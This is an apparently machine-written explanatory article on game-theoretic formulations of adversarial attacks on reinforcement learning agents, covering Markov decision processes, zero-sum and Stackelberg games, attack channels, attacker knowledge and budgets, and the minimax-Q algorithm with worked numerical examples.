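# Game-theoretic formulations of adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents

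## Markov decision processes and zero-sum games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. An adversarial attack is interference meant to make the agent perform badly. The attacker may distort the agent's camera image, override some of the commands it sends to its motors, corrupt its reward signal, or act against it as another player in the same environment. Researchers commonly model this as a game between the agent, which tries to maximize its total reward, and the attacker, which usually tries to minimize that reward.

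Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents can take the form of many different games. In some, the attacker has its own actions, while in others it sometimes chooses the agent's actions. The choice of game affects how much reward the agent can secure, whether it should act at random, and whether anyone can compute its best policy. All of these games build on the Markov decision process, which describes one decision-maker in an uncertain environment, and the zero-sum game, which describes two decision-makers with opposite interests.

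### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single agent that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. The agent then receives a reward, which averages R(s,a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. For a rolling cart, position alone is usually not enough, because the next position also depends on the speed.

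A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state. When the agent follows a policy it collects a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1

A small γ makes the agent give the most weight to near-term rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Michael Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* brought games of this kind into reinforcement learning. It also interprets γ as the probability that play continues after the current move.

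The state value V_π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π. The Q-value Q_π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows π from then on. Without the subscript, V and Q stand here for the values under the best possible policy, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max_a Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. V appears on both sides of this definition, but with finitely many states and γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies it. An agent that knows Q can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

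That method yields a deterministic policy. Every MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises, never changes over time, and does at least as well as any other policy from every starting state. Littman stresses that the policy is deterministic because optimal play in zero-sum games can require randomising.

### Learning Q-values from experience

If a designer knows P and R, value iteration solves the equation. It starts from any guess at V, computes the right-hand sides, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Usually nobody knows P and R. Value iteration is a form of dynamic programming. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that dynamic programming and reinforcement learning both solve the Bellman equation, and differ largely in that reinforcement learning works from observed transitions instead of a complete model.

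Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard example. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far an update moves the old estimate toward the new one. Suppose the entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the entry moves halfway toward it, from 4 to 7.

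Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 under three conditions. Rewards must be bounded, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry must have an infinite sum, so that no early error is permanent, but a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies out. The proof also assumes that the values are stored in a table. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations, and this caveat applies to the neural networks in most modern agents.

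The MDP framework assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed. An attacker that follows a fixed rule, depending only on the current state and the agent's action, satisfies this assumption, so the agent can treat it as part of the environment and still faces an ordinary MDP. If the attacker adapts to the agent, the same action in the same state may have different results over time, which violates the assumption and requires game theory.

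### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

The simplest zero-sum game is a matrix game. Two players simultaneously choose one action each from a finite list, and a table gives the payoff to one of them, here the agent. The other player receives the negative of that payoff. In rock, paper, scissors, the agent's payoffs are as follows.

| Agent plays | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
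|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy makes one choice with certainty. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the choices, and the player draws one at random according to them. A best response is a strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock, so an agent that plays any pure strategy loses 1 to an opponent that has worked out which one it is.

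Now let the agent play each action with probability 1/3. Against rock its expected payoff is (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0, and the sum is the same against paper and scissors. It cannot lose on average whatever the opponent does. Nor can any other strategy guarantee more. Write p_R, p_P and p_S for the agent's three probabilities and v for the payoff it wants to guarantee. The guarantee has to hold against each of the opponent's actions:

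p_P − p_S ≥ v (against rock)

p_S − p_R ≥ v (against paper)

p_R − p_P ≥ v (against scissors)

The left-hand sides add up to 0, so 3v cannot exceed 0. If v equals 0, the inequalities require the three probabilities to be equal. Littman obtains the same answer by linear programming, a general method for maximising a quantity under constraints of this form, which works for a matrix game of any size.

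Checking only the opponent's pure strategies was enough here, as it always is once the agent has fixed its probabilities. The agent's payoff against a mixed strategy is an average of its payoffs against pure strategies, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The opponent therefore has a pure best response. The agent needs to randomise because the opponent could otherwise predict its action.

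John von Neumann proved the general result in 1928, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*. In the notation of MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*, where X and Y are the two players' mixed strategies and A is the payoff matrix, every finite two-player zero-sum game satisfies

max_X min_Y XᵀAY = min_Y max_X XᵀAY = v

The left side is the highest payoff the agent can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can limit it. Their common value v is the value of the game. The two sides can differ if both players are restricted to pure strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the left side is then −1 and the right side is 1, whereas both are 0 when mixed strategies are allowed.

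A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Most games that are not zero-sum can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees little if the other player departs from the equilibrium. In a finite zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same payoff, v, and each player's equilibrium strategy secures v whatever the opponent does, because the opponent can gain only by harming that player. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) observes that assuming a rational opponent wants to do the most damage is correct in zero-sum games but unreasonable in others. An attacker that wants to steer a delivery robot to a particular address, and does not care how much reward the robot collects, therefore falls outside this theory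 unless the modeller rewrites the attacker's aim as a loss to the robot.

### Two-player zero-sum Markov games

A matrix game ends after one move, but an attacked agent usually has to keep acting. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) introduced a model that combines repeated decisions with conflict, which computer scientists mostly call a Markov game. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit his paper with the first general dynamic model of a game and with proving that an equilibrium exists in stationary strategies, which depend on the current state but not on the time step.

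Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, define the two-player zero-sum version by six items: a set of states, a set of actions for the agent, a set of actions for the opponent, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The only change from the MDP is that rewards R(s,a,o) and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a,o) now depend on the opponent's action o as well as the agent's action a. Both players know the state and choose at the same time. The agent maximises the expected return and the opponent minimises it. The optimal values satisfy

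V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a,o)

Q(s,a,o) = R(s,a,o) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,o) V(s′)

The equations have the same form as the Bellman equation, with a matrix game in place of the maximum. In each state s, the values Q(s,a,o) form the game's payoff matrix, which includes future rewards, and V(s) is the value of that game.

An agent stands outside a building with two doors, left and right, and a guard can block one door at a time. If the guard picks the same door as the agent, they try again. If the guard picks the other door, the agent gets in and collects a reward of 1 per step forever, starting from the next step. With γ = 0.9, being inside is worth 10, so getting through is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A blocked attempt is worth 0.9V, where V is the value of being outside. By symmetry, both sides choose each door with probability 1/2, which gives V = ½ × 9 + ½ × 0.9V, or V ≈ 8.18. An agent that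 always tries the left door can expect 0, because the guard can block that door every time.

MDPs and matrix games are both special cases of the zero-sum Markov game. If the opponent has only one action, the minimum over its actions drops out, leaving a maximum over the agent's mixed strategies of an average over its actions. The agent attains this maximum by always choosing the best action, so the equation reduces to the Bellman optimality equation for an MDP. If the game instead has only one state, every round repeats the same matrix game. When the value of one round is v, the equation becomes V = v + γV, so V = v/(1 − γ), and the agent's best policy is to play its optimal matrix-game strategy in every round. Setting γ to 0 gives the one-shot matrix game.

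Littman presented the Markov game in 1994 as an extension of the MDP. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he reverses this view and writes that "MDPs are a restriction". He had learned that Shapley's model dates from 1953 and MDPs from 1957, and that value iteration had already been shown to converge for the more general model. Shapley's original model had no explicit discount factor γ. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* recounts that it assumed play ends with probability 1, which is consistent with reading γ as the probability that play continues.

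Value iteration works in a zero-sum Markov game for the same reason as in an MDP. Lagoudakis and Parr note that each round of updates is a contraction with rate γ, meaning it shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times its former size. At γ = 0.9, forty-four rounds bring the error below 1 per cent of its initial size. Each update requires solving a linear program, whereas an MDP update only requires finding the largest number in a list. Minimax-Q, Littman's algorithm for learning these values from experience, likewise replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with a linear program.

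Unlike an MDP, a Markov game may have no deterministic optimal policy, as the two-door example shows, although it always has a stationary one.

### Committing to a strategy and revealing the move

So far the players have moved at the same time, but in attacks on deployed agents, a company often trains and releases a policy before an attacker studies it. Economists model this order as a Stackelberg game, which Bosansky, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) define as a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and announces it publicly, and a follower plays a best response.

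In a zero-sum game, moving first does not hurt a leader that commits to a mixed strategy. The opponent will answer the announced probabilities with the reply that minimises the leader's payoff, so the leader should choose the probabilities whose worst-case payoff is highest. That payoff is the left side of the minimax theorem, and by the theorem it equals v. For example, an opponent cannot benefit from knowing that the agent plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. In games that are not zero-sum, the leader may profit from the announcement. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) show that the leader's possible payoffs are at least as good as those it could get in equilibrium when both players move together.

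Matters change if the follower also sees the action that the leader has drawn. Randomising is then useless, because the follower answers each action as it comes. In rock, paper, scissors the leader's payoff falls from 0 to −1. At the two doors, a guard who sees which way the agent is heading before choosing a door keeps it out for good, and the value falls from 8.18 to 0. In the equation for V(s) the change looks small. The opponent now minimises separately for each action a, so the minimum moves inside the sum, and the best the agent can do is

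V(s) = max_a min_o Q(s,a,o)

Littman gives this formula for games with alternating turns, such as backgammon. It shows that a deterministic policy is enough in these games, because the player who moves second sees the first player's move even if it was chosen at random.

Sun, Perlaza and Jean-Marie (2022), in *2 × 2 Zero-Sum Games with Commitments and Noisy Observations*, studied what lies between the two extremes. Their leader commits to a mixed strategy, which the follower knows exactly, and the follower also gets a possibly wrong report of the action drawn. In one of their examples the leader picks a column, the follower picks a row, and the leader pays the follower the amount in the cell:

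| | Leader plays column 1 | Leader plays column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower plays row 1 | −8 | 6 |
| Follower plays row 2 | 2 | −2 |

If the follower sees only the commitment, the leader should play column 1 with probability 4/9. Either row then yields an expected payment of −2/9, so the leader gains slightly. If the follower sees the column itself, the leader does best to play column 1 and pays 2. If the follower sees a report of the column that is right 90 per cent of the time, the formula of Sun and colleagues gives a payment of about 1.51, so a fairly reliable leak causes most of the loss that a perfect one would.

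Sun and colleagues prove that in these two-by-two games, seeing the leader's action helps the follower only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is mixed. Their other example has rows (−5, 1) and (−6, 3). The leader always plays column 1 and the follower answers with row 1, so the payment is −5 whether or not the follower sees the leader's action.

A deployed agent commits to the probabilities in its policy and uses a random number generator to draw each action. In a finite zero-sum game, an attacker gains nothing by copying the policy if it is optimal. If the attacker can also predict the random numbers, or react after the agent has moved, the game is different and its value to the agent may be lower.

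### From a robustness question to a game

A designer who asks how an agent copes with disturbances has not yet posed a game. If the disturbances follow some fixed distribution, whether of sensor noise or of opponents met at random, the designer can average over them, and the problem remains an MDP. The game appears when the designer replaces the average with a minimum. Let J(π,μ) be the expected return when the agent follows policy π and the attacker follows policy μ. The robustness of a given policy π is then

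min_μ J(π,μ)

and the most robust policy is the one that maximises this quantity. Littman introduces the criterion as a way out of a difficulty. Against different opponents different policies come out best, so there is often no single best policy, and game theorists settle the matter by rating each policy "with respect to the opponent that makes it look the worst".

A drawback of the minimum, which Littman also points out, is that it favours cautious policies that can force a draw over bold ones that win heavily against some opponents and lose heavily to others. Against someone who always plays rock, the cautious mixture earns 0 on average, while playing paper earns 1 every time.

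The two-door example shows why the minimum over guards matters. Against a guard who picks a door at random each time, the policy that always tries the left door and the policy that flips a coin both earn an expected return of 8.18, so measuring returns against that guard will never distinguish them. Against the guard that harms each policy most, the coin-flipping policy still earns 8.18 and the always-left policy earns 0.

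## Stating what the attacker controls, sees and knows

The worst-case return min_μ J(π,μ) depends on which policies μ the attacker may use. In the two-door example, the agent can expect a return of 8.18 if the guard can block one door at a time, and 0 if the guard can block both. A designer therefore has to state what the attacker can alter, what it sees before it acts, what it wants and how much it may do before choosing an algorithm.

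### The four attack channels

An agent and its environment exchange information several times within one time step, and McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, treat each exchange as a place where an attacker can interfere. They use a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives an observation o, such as a camera image, instead of the state s itself. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation always reveals the state. For a delivery robot in an office building, one time step under attack runs in this order:

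1. State. The environment enters state s, and the attacker may change it to s†, for instance by carrying the robot to another corridor. The change affects everything later in the step: what the camera shows, what reward the robot's action earns and where the robot goes next.
2. Observation. The environment generates o, and the attacker may replace it with o†, for instance by feeding the robot a false image. The robot chooses its action from o†, but the reward and the next state still depend on where it really is.
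3. Action. The robot chooses a, and the attacker may replace it with a†, so that the motors turn right when the robot meant to turn left. The reward and the next state follow from a†.
4. Reward. The environment generates r, and the attacker may report r† instead. The next state does not change.

Falsifying rewards does not change the behaviour of an agent that has finished learning and whose policy ignores past rewards. It can still lower the agent's score in the model of McMahan and colleagues, because they count the rewards the agent receives rather than the ones the environment generated. If the agent is still learning, false rewards can also change its policy.

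In a variant of the state channel, the attacker moves the robot after it has chosen an action but before the environment executes that action. A robot that chose to turn left at one junction then makes the turn from its new position. McMahan and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker moves the robot before it chooses, and note that their results hold for both timings.

Surveys sometimes use broader categories. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The environment includes the transition probabilities as well as the current state, and an attacker can change those probabilities by, for example, making a road slippery. Tampering with the policy falls outside the four channels because the attacker replaces the agent's strategy instead of playing against it.

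### Feasible sets

An attacker can rarely make any change it likes. Some changes are physically impossible and others would give it away. McMahan and colleagues therefore define a feasible set B at each of the four points:

B(s) contains the allowed states

B(s,o) contains the allowed observations

B(s,o,a) contains the allowed actions

B(s,o,a,r) contains the allowed rewards

The later sets depend on more variables because the attacker's options may depend on what has already happened in the step. A false camera image, for example, may have to resemble the true one. To close a channel, the modeller allows only the true item, as in B(s,o,a) = {a}. A feasible set can also exclude the true item, which forces the attacker to make a change.

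In a small experiment by McMahan and colleagues, the damage an attacker can do depends heavily on which channel it attacks. The agent has 20 moves to cross a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each move that ends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible return is 3. The attacker may interfere only in two unguarded areas near the edges, and the agent's original route passes through one of them. The best attack on the agent's state cuts its return from 3 to 0, the best attack on its observations cuts it to −100, and the best attack on its actions cuts it to −160.

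Changing the state did the least damage of the three powers, although it looks like the greatest. The attacker could put the agent in the lava, but the agent saw where it was and left at once. An agent that knew which areas were unguarded could take a route between them and still earn 3 under the strongest attack. That result depends on the feasible sets being right, since an attacker able to act anywhere on the grid could have reached the new route too.

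### Overriding the agent or opposing it

An action attacker replaces the agent's action a with a†, so the reward is R(s,a†). The guard at the two doors instead takes its own action o, as do the opponents in Littman's Markov games, and the reward R(s,a,o) depends on both actions. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes attackers like the guard, whose actions enter the transition probabilities alongside the agent's.

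An action attacker can do at most what the agent could do to itself, while an opponent such as the guard can do things the agent never could but leaves the agent in control of its own moves. Suppose the guard leaves and an attacker takes over the agent's steering instead. Both doors are open, so swapping left for right does no damage, and the agent gets in on its first attempt for a return of 9. But if the agent could also drive into a ditch, the attacker could make it do so, and the guard could not.

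If an attacker could replace every action with any other, the agent's choices would have no effect. Models of action attacks therefore restrict the set of feasible replacements, or let the attacker take over only with probability κ at each step.

An action attack can still be written as a Markov game. The agent proposes a, the attacker then chooses a† from the feasible set, and the reward is R(s,a†) regardless of what the agent proposed. The general theory then applies, but a policy that is robust in this game need not be robust against a guard.

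### Knowing the policy and seeing the action

In McMahan and colleagues' model, the attacker sees the state, observation, action and reward in turn, and decides whether to change each one after seeing it. Many attackers see less. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) studies an attacker that cannot interact with the agent's environment and only observes the agent's actions and rewards. The attacker trains substitute models on related tasks and relies on the fact that inputs that fool one neural network tend to fool another.

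Researchers usually sort attackers by their access to the agent's network. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a white-box attacker can read the policy network and a black-box attacker cannot. One of the paper's black-box attackers records the Q-values that the agent computes for various observations, trains a copy on them, designs an attack against the copy and uses it on the original.

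This distinction does little to determine the order of moves, which depends mainly on whether the attacker knows the policy or sees the action drawn from it. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that a follower may in theory observe the leader's mixed strategy, but in practice more commonly observes only the action taken.

An attacker can know the agent's current action without knowing its policy, and vice versa. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an action attacker that receives the state, the action the agent has just drawn and the distance to the attacker's own goal, but no information about the agent's internal structure. Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave opponents in two-player games access to the target's action output, its estimate of the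 state's value or its network's internal activations. If such a query returns probabilities or a fresh random draw, the attacker learns about the policy but not which move the target is making.

An observation attacker cannot see the agent's final action before attacking, because the agent chooses that action after seeing the false observation. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains an observation attacker against a self-driving car and gives it the action the car would take without an attack. This is information about the car's policy, not its final action, because the car chooses again after the attacker changes its inputs.

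Designers should be cautious about assuming that the policy will stay secret. McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker that knows neither the policy nor the environment can learn its best attack by interacting with both. In the experiments of Casper and colleagues, the best white-box attackers did as well after 5 million time steps as a black-box attacker after 50 million. Secrecy made the attacker's training about ten times longer, which may protect an agent that is hard to practise against but not one that anybody can download.

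The game also depends on what the agent and its designer know. If the designer ignored the possibility of attack, the policy is fixed and only the attacker optimises. A designer who expects attacks can choose the policy that performs best under the worst-case attack. McMahan and colleagues advise against preparing for one known method of attack, since the attacker could lie about its method to lure the agent into a policy that suits the attacker. An agent prepared for attacks in general may still be unable to tell whether one is under way, because it sees only the altered item.

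### How move order changes the value

Suppose the agent and the attacker each have two actions, and the agent receives the following payoffs, which the attacker wants to minimize.

| | Attacker plays X | Attacker plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays action 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent plays action 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the attacker sees the agent's action before choosing its own, it answers action 1 with Y, and the agent gets 0. It answers action 2 with X, and the agent gets 1. The agent therefore does best to play action 2.

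If they move at once, let p be the probability that the agent plays action 1. Its expected payoff is

3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p against X

0p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against Y

The first rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/4. The agent then gets 1.5 on average whatever the attacker does. The attacker can keep the agent from averaging more than 1.5 by playing X and Y with probability 1/2 each, because action 1 then yields (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and action 2 yields (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

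If the agent sees the attacker's action first, it plays action 1 against X for a payoff of 3, and action 2 against Y for a payoff of 2. The attacker therefore plays Y, and the agent gets 2.

The same table can therefore have a value of 1, 1.5 or 2. In any zero-sum game, seeing the other player's action before moving is at least as good as moving at the same time.

An agent that is wrong about whether the attacker sees its action before moving can secure less than it otherwise would. If it mixes with p = 1/4 and the attacker does see its action, it gets 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.75, when it could have secured 1 by always playing action 2. If it always plays action 2 because it wrongly believes the attacker sees its action, it secures only 1 when it could have secured 1.5 by mixing with p = 1/4. Choosing the wrong mixture also lowers the payoff it can secure.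 At p = 1/2, an attacker that knows the policy would always play Y, and the agent would get 1 on average.

The same choice arises in models of disturbed physical and economic systems. In Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, the next state is f(s,a,w), where f is a known function and w is random noise. The attacker chooses the noise distribution ψ from an allowed set. With γ as the discount factor, the value when the attacker sees the current action satisfies

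V(s) = max_a { R(s,a) + γ min_ψ E_w[ V(f(s,a,w)) ] }

and the value when it does not see the action satisfies

V(s) = max_π min_ψ E_a,w[ R(s,a) + γ V(f(s,a,w)) ]

E is the average over the random quantities in its subscript. As in Markov games, the agent may need to randomise only in the second case, where the attacker picks one ψ for the whole mixture.

Wang and colleagues suggest the first model for managing an investment portfolio, where the market may react to the trades. They suggest the second for a factory that makes goods to order, where customers do not time their orders based on how fast the factory is working. The first model would make the factory's policy needlessly cautious.

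When the attacker is a neural network, the order of play can depend on whether the network receives the agent's action as an input. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that training should be expected to produce a deterministic agent if it does and a randomising one if it does not. In his example, the agent chooses between two actions that may win a prize of 10. The attacker sets the probability of winning with action a anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, while action b always wins with probability 0.7. If the attacker sees the action, the expected prize is 6 for a and 7 for b, so the agent chooses b.

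The order of moves makes no difference to these numbers. An attacker that had to commit first would also set the chance of winning with a to 0.6, since doing so has no downside for it, and the agent would again choose b. Move order matters when harming one action means leaving another alone. Suppose both actions win with probability 0.9 and the attacker can lower only one of them to 0.6. If the attacker sees the agent's choice before acting, the agent gets 6 on average. If it does not, the agent can choose at random and get (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5 on average.

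The attack channel often determines who moves first. An attacker who alters actions moves after the agent has sampled one, while an attacker who alters the state moves before the agent, which sees the altered state and then acts. McMahan and colleagues show that when the agent sees the full state and its observations are not falsified, the interaction is a turn-based game in which each player knows the earlier moves and the agent gains nothing by randomising. Under an observation attack, the game no longer has this form, because the agent moves second without knowing what the attacker did.

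### What the attacker wants

McMahan and colleagues model the attacker as maximising the discounted sum of a reward function g(s,a,r). Setting g = −r gives a zero-sum game, in which the attacker minimises the agent's return. Any other g gives a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. For example, an attacker that wants the agent to follow a target policy π† receives 1 whenever the agent takes the action that π† prescribes, and 0 otherwise. This attack may barely change the agent's return if the target policy has a high return.

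Wei and colleagues argue that zero-sum games are poorly suited to self-driving cars. Their car's reward at each step is its speed as a fraction of a reference maximum, minus 1 if there is a safety failure such as a collision. An attacker that minimised this reward would gain as much in one step by stopping a car at full speed as by causing a crash. They therefore reward their attacker only for safety failures. This attacker is better at finding crashes, but it does not try to slow the car down, so it gives no worst-case figure for the car's total reward.

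The minimax value remains useful when the attacker's aim is unknown or differs from minimising return, because it is a lower bound on the agent's return against any attacker with the modelled powers. If a policy secures a return of 1.5 against an attacker that minimises return, it secures at least 1.5 against any other attacker with the same powers. This bound does not apply to an attacker that can make changes outside the feasible set or that sees more than the model allows.

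A designer who knows g can sometimes do better. McMahan and colleagues define the best defence as

max_π min_{ν ∈ BR(π)} V₁(π,ν)

where V₁ is the agent's expected return and BR(π) is the set of attacker policies that are best for the attacker when the agent follows π. The minimum now covers only these policies, so it cannot be lower than a minimum over all of them. In the zero-sum case the two are equal.

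An example from Garrido-Merchán shows how large the difference can be. Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays X | Attacker plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays action 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Agent plays action 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The agent gets at least 2 against any attacker by playing action 1. If it commits to playing action 1 with probability just under 1/2, this attacker prefers Y, and the agent gets almost (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. The gain depends on judging the attacker correctly. Against an attacker who only wants to do harm and plays X, the same mixture yields about (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, less than the 2 the agent could have secured.

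A return measured against one attacker is not a lower bound on the return against others. Garrido-Merchán describes a game that alternates between two states whatever the players do, with discount factor γ = 0.9. In the first state, the agent wins 1 if both players choose the same action and loses 1 otherwise. In the second, action 1 earns it 0 or 3 and action 2 earns it 2 or −1, depending on whether the opponent plays its first or second action. Starting from the first state, an agent that plays action 1 with probability 0.8 in both states earns 6.71 against an opponent that plays its first action with probability 0.25. The value of the game from that state is 4.74, which is the most any policy can guarantee.

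This agent's policy guarantees far less. The most damaging opponent plays its second action in the first state, which gives the agent an average payoff of −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and its first action in the second state, which gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The agent's return from the first state is then (−0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4)/(1 − 0.9²), or about −1.26. Testing only against the original opponent would have given a return of 6.71.

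### Limits on size, number and timing

Feasible sets already limit the size of each change. For instance, a modeller may allow only images that differ from the true one by a small amount per pixel. When the attacker changes a noise distribution, Wang and colleagues can limit the change by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the original distribution into the altered one.

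A limit on the number of attacks, by contrast, makes the attacker's choices at different time steps depend on each other. Wei and colleagues let x_t be 1 if the attacker attacks at step t and 0 otherwise, and require the sum of all x_t to stay within a budget. The attacker chooses when to attack as well as what to change, and timing can account for most of the damage. Suppose an agent is about to earn rewards of 1, 1, 5 and 1, and an attacker can cancel one of them. Canceling one at random leaves the agent with 6 of its 8 points on average, while canceling the 5 leaves it with 3.

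The state must include the number of attacks remaining, since an attacker with one attack left should behave differently from one with ten. The attacker trained by Wei and colleagues sees this number. The car's 26 inputs describe only its own motion and that of nearby vehicles, so it cannot tell whether another attack is possible.

Wei and colleagues defend such budgets by arguing that dangerous moments in driving are rare and that constant attacks during training make a car too cautious. A policy designed for a small budget has no guarantee against a larger one. In their tests, the car did hold up under continuous attack, with a collision rate 26.83 per cent lower than that of the best earlier methods and a similar success rate, but these results don't guarantee the same performance against attacks they didn't try.

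### Matching the attack to a game

In the table below, the attacker minimises the agent's return in every row except the last, and the agent sees the full state unless otherwise noted. A limit on the number of attacks adds a counter to the state. If the agent cannot see the counter, the game becomes partially observable.

| What the attacker controls | What it sees before choosing | Order of moves | Type of game |
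|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel, or its own actions, against a policy that never changes | The state and whatever it alters | The agent has already committed | An MDP for the attacker |
| Its own actions in a shared world | The state | Both at once | Zero-sum Markov game; the agent may have to randomise |
| Its own actions, or the transition probabilities | The state and the agent's action | Agent, then attacker | Turn-based zero-sum Markov game |
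| Its own actions, which the agent sees | The state | Attacker, then agent | Turn-based zero-sum Markov game |
| The state | The state before the change | Attacker, then agent | Turn-based zero-sum Markov game |
| The agent's action, within a feasible set | The state and the action drawn | Agent, then attacker | Turn-based zero-sum Markov game |
| The agent's action, with probability κ | The state but not the action drawn | Both at once | Zero-sum Markov game |
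| The agent's observation | The true state and observation | Attacker, then agent, which sees only the false observation | Partially observable turn-based game |
| The reward, if the agent's return counts received rewards | The state, action and true reward | Agent, then attacker | Turn-based zero-sum Markov game |
| Any of these, with a reward function of its own | The agent's policy, and whatever the channel reveals | The agent commits, then the attacker responds | General-sum Stackelberg game |

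## Attackers that act at the same time as the agent: minimax-Q

If a guard picks a door while the agent is still choosing, the guard is an attacker with its own actions, and the two are playing a zero-sum Markov game. A designer who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can solve that game by value iteration. Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in 1994, instead learns the solution from experience, much as Q-learning does for an MDP. In his retrospective, Littman traces the idea to a video game called "sumo". He realised Q-learning could not find a good strategy for it, because a player needs some random behaviour to deceive the opponent.

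### What the formulation assumes

Minimax-Q assumes a zero-sum Markov game, in which the agent and the opponent have separate action sets, A and O, and exactly opposed rewards. Both see the current state, and each chooses its action without seeing the other's current move. Minimax-Q also assumes that, after each step, the agent sees which action the opponent took.

Minimax-Q takes the minimum over the opponent's actions o, whereas an attacker that takes control of the agent minimises over the agent's own actions a.

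The agent keeps a separate estimate for every pair of actions, so it has to see the opponent's action afterwards to know which estimate to update. With two doors, the agent can infer the guard's choice from the outcome. If it gets in on the left, the guard was on the right. With three doors, an agent that gets in cannot tell which of the other two the guard was blocking, so minimax-Q would not apply unless the agent could see the guard. The agent needs to see the opponent's actions only during training, because the finished policy depends only on the state. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023) assumes that the opponent shows its actions while the agent learns and hides them later.

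The assumption that the agent and its opponent have opposed rewards is the safest one for a designer to get wrong, because the minimax value is a lower bound on the agent's return whatever the opponent's goals are. A better policy may exist against an opponent with other goals, but it is much harder to find. Littman doubts that general-sum games can be meaningfully solved. Hu and Wellman extended minimax-Q to these games by computing a Nash equilibrium at each update, but Lee notes that their convergence proof needs restrictive assumptions.

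### Shapley's recursion

In each state of a zero-sum Markov game, the values Q(s,a,o) serve as the payoffs of a matrix game. The opponent answers any mixture π with the action that makes the agent's expected payoff lowest, so the agent's best choice is the mixture whose lowest payoff is highest:

V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a,o)

The Q-values include the discounted value of the next state, so the equation defines V in terms of itself. Shapley proved in 1953 that it has a unique solution. Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki (2025), in *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games*, also state his result from the opponent's side, where μ(o|s) is the probability that the opponent takes action o:

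V(s) = min_μ max_a Σ_o μ(o|s) Q(s,a,o)

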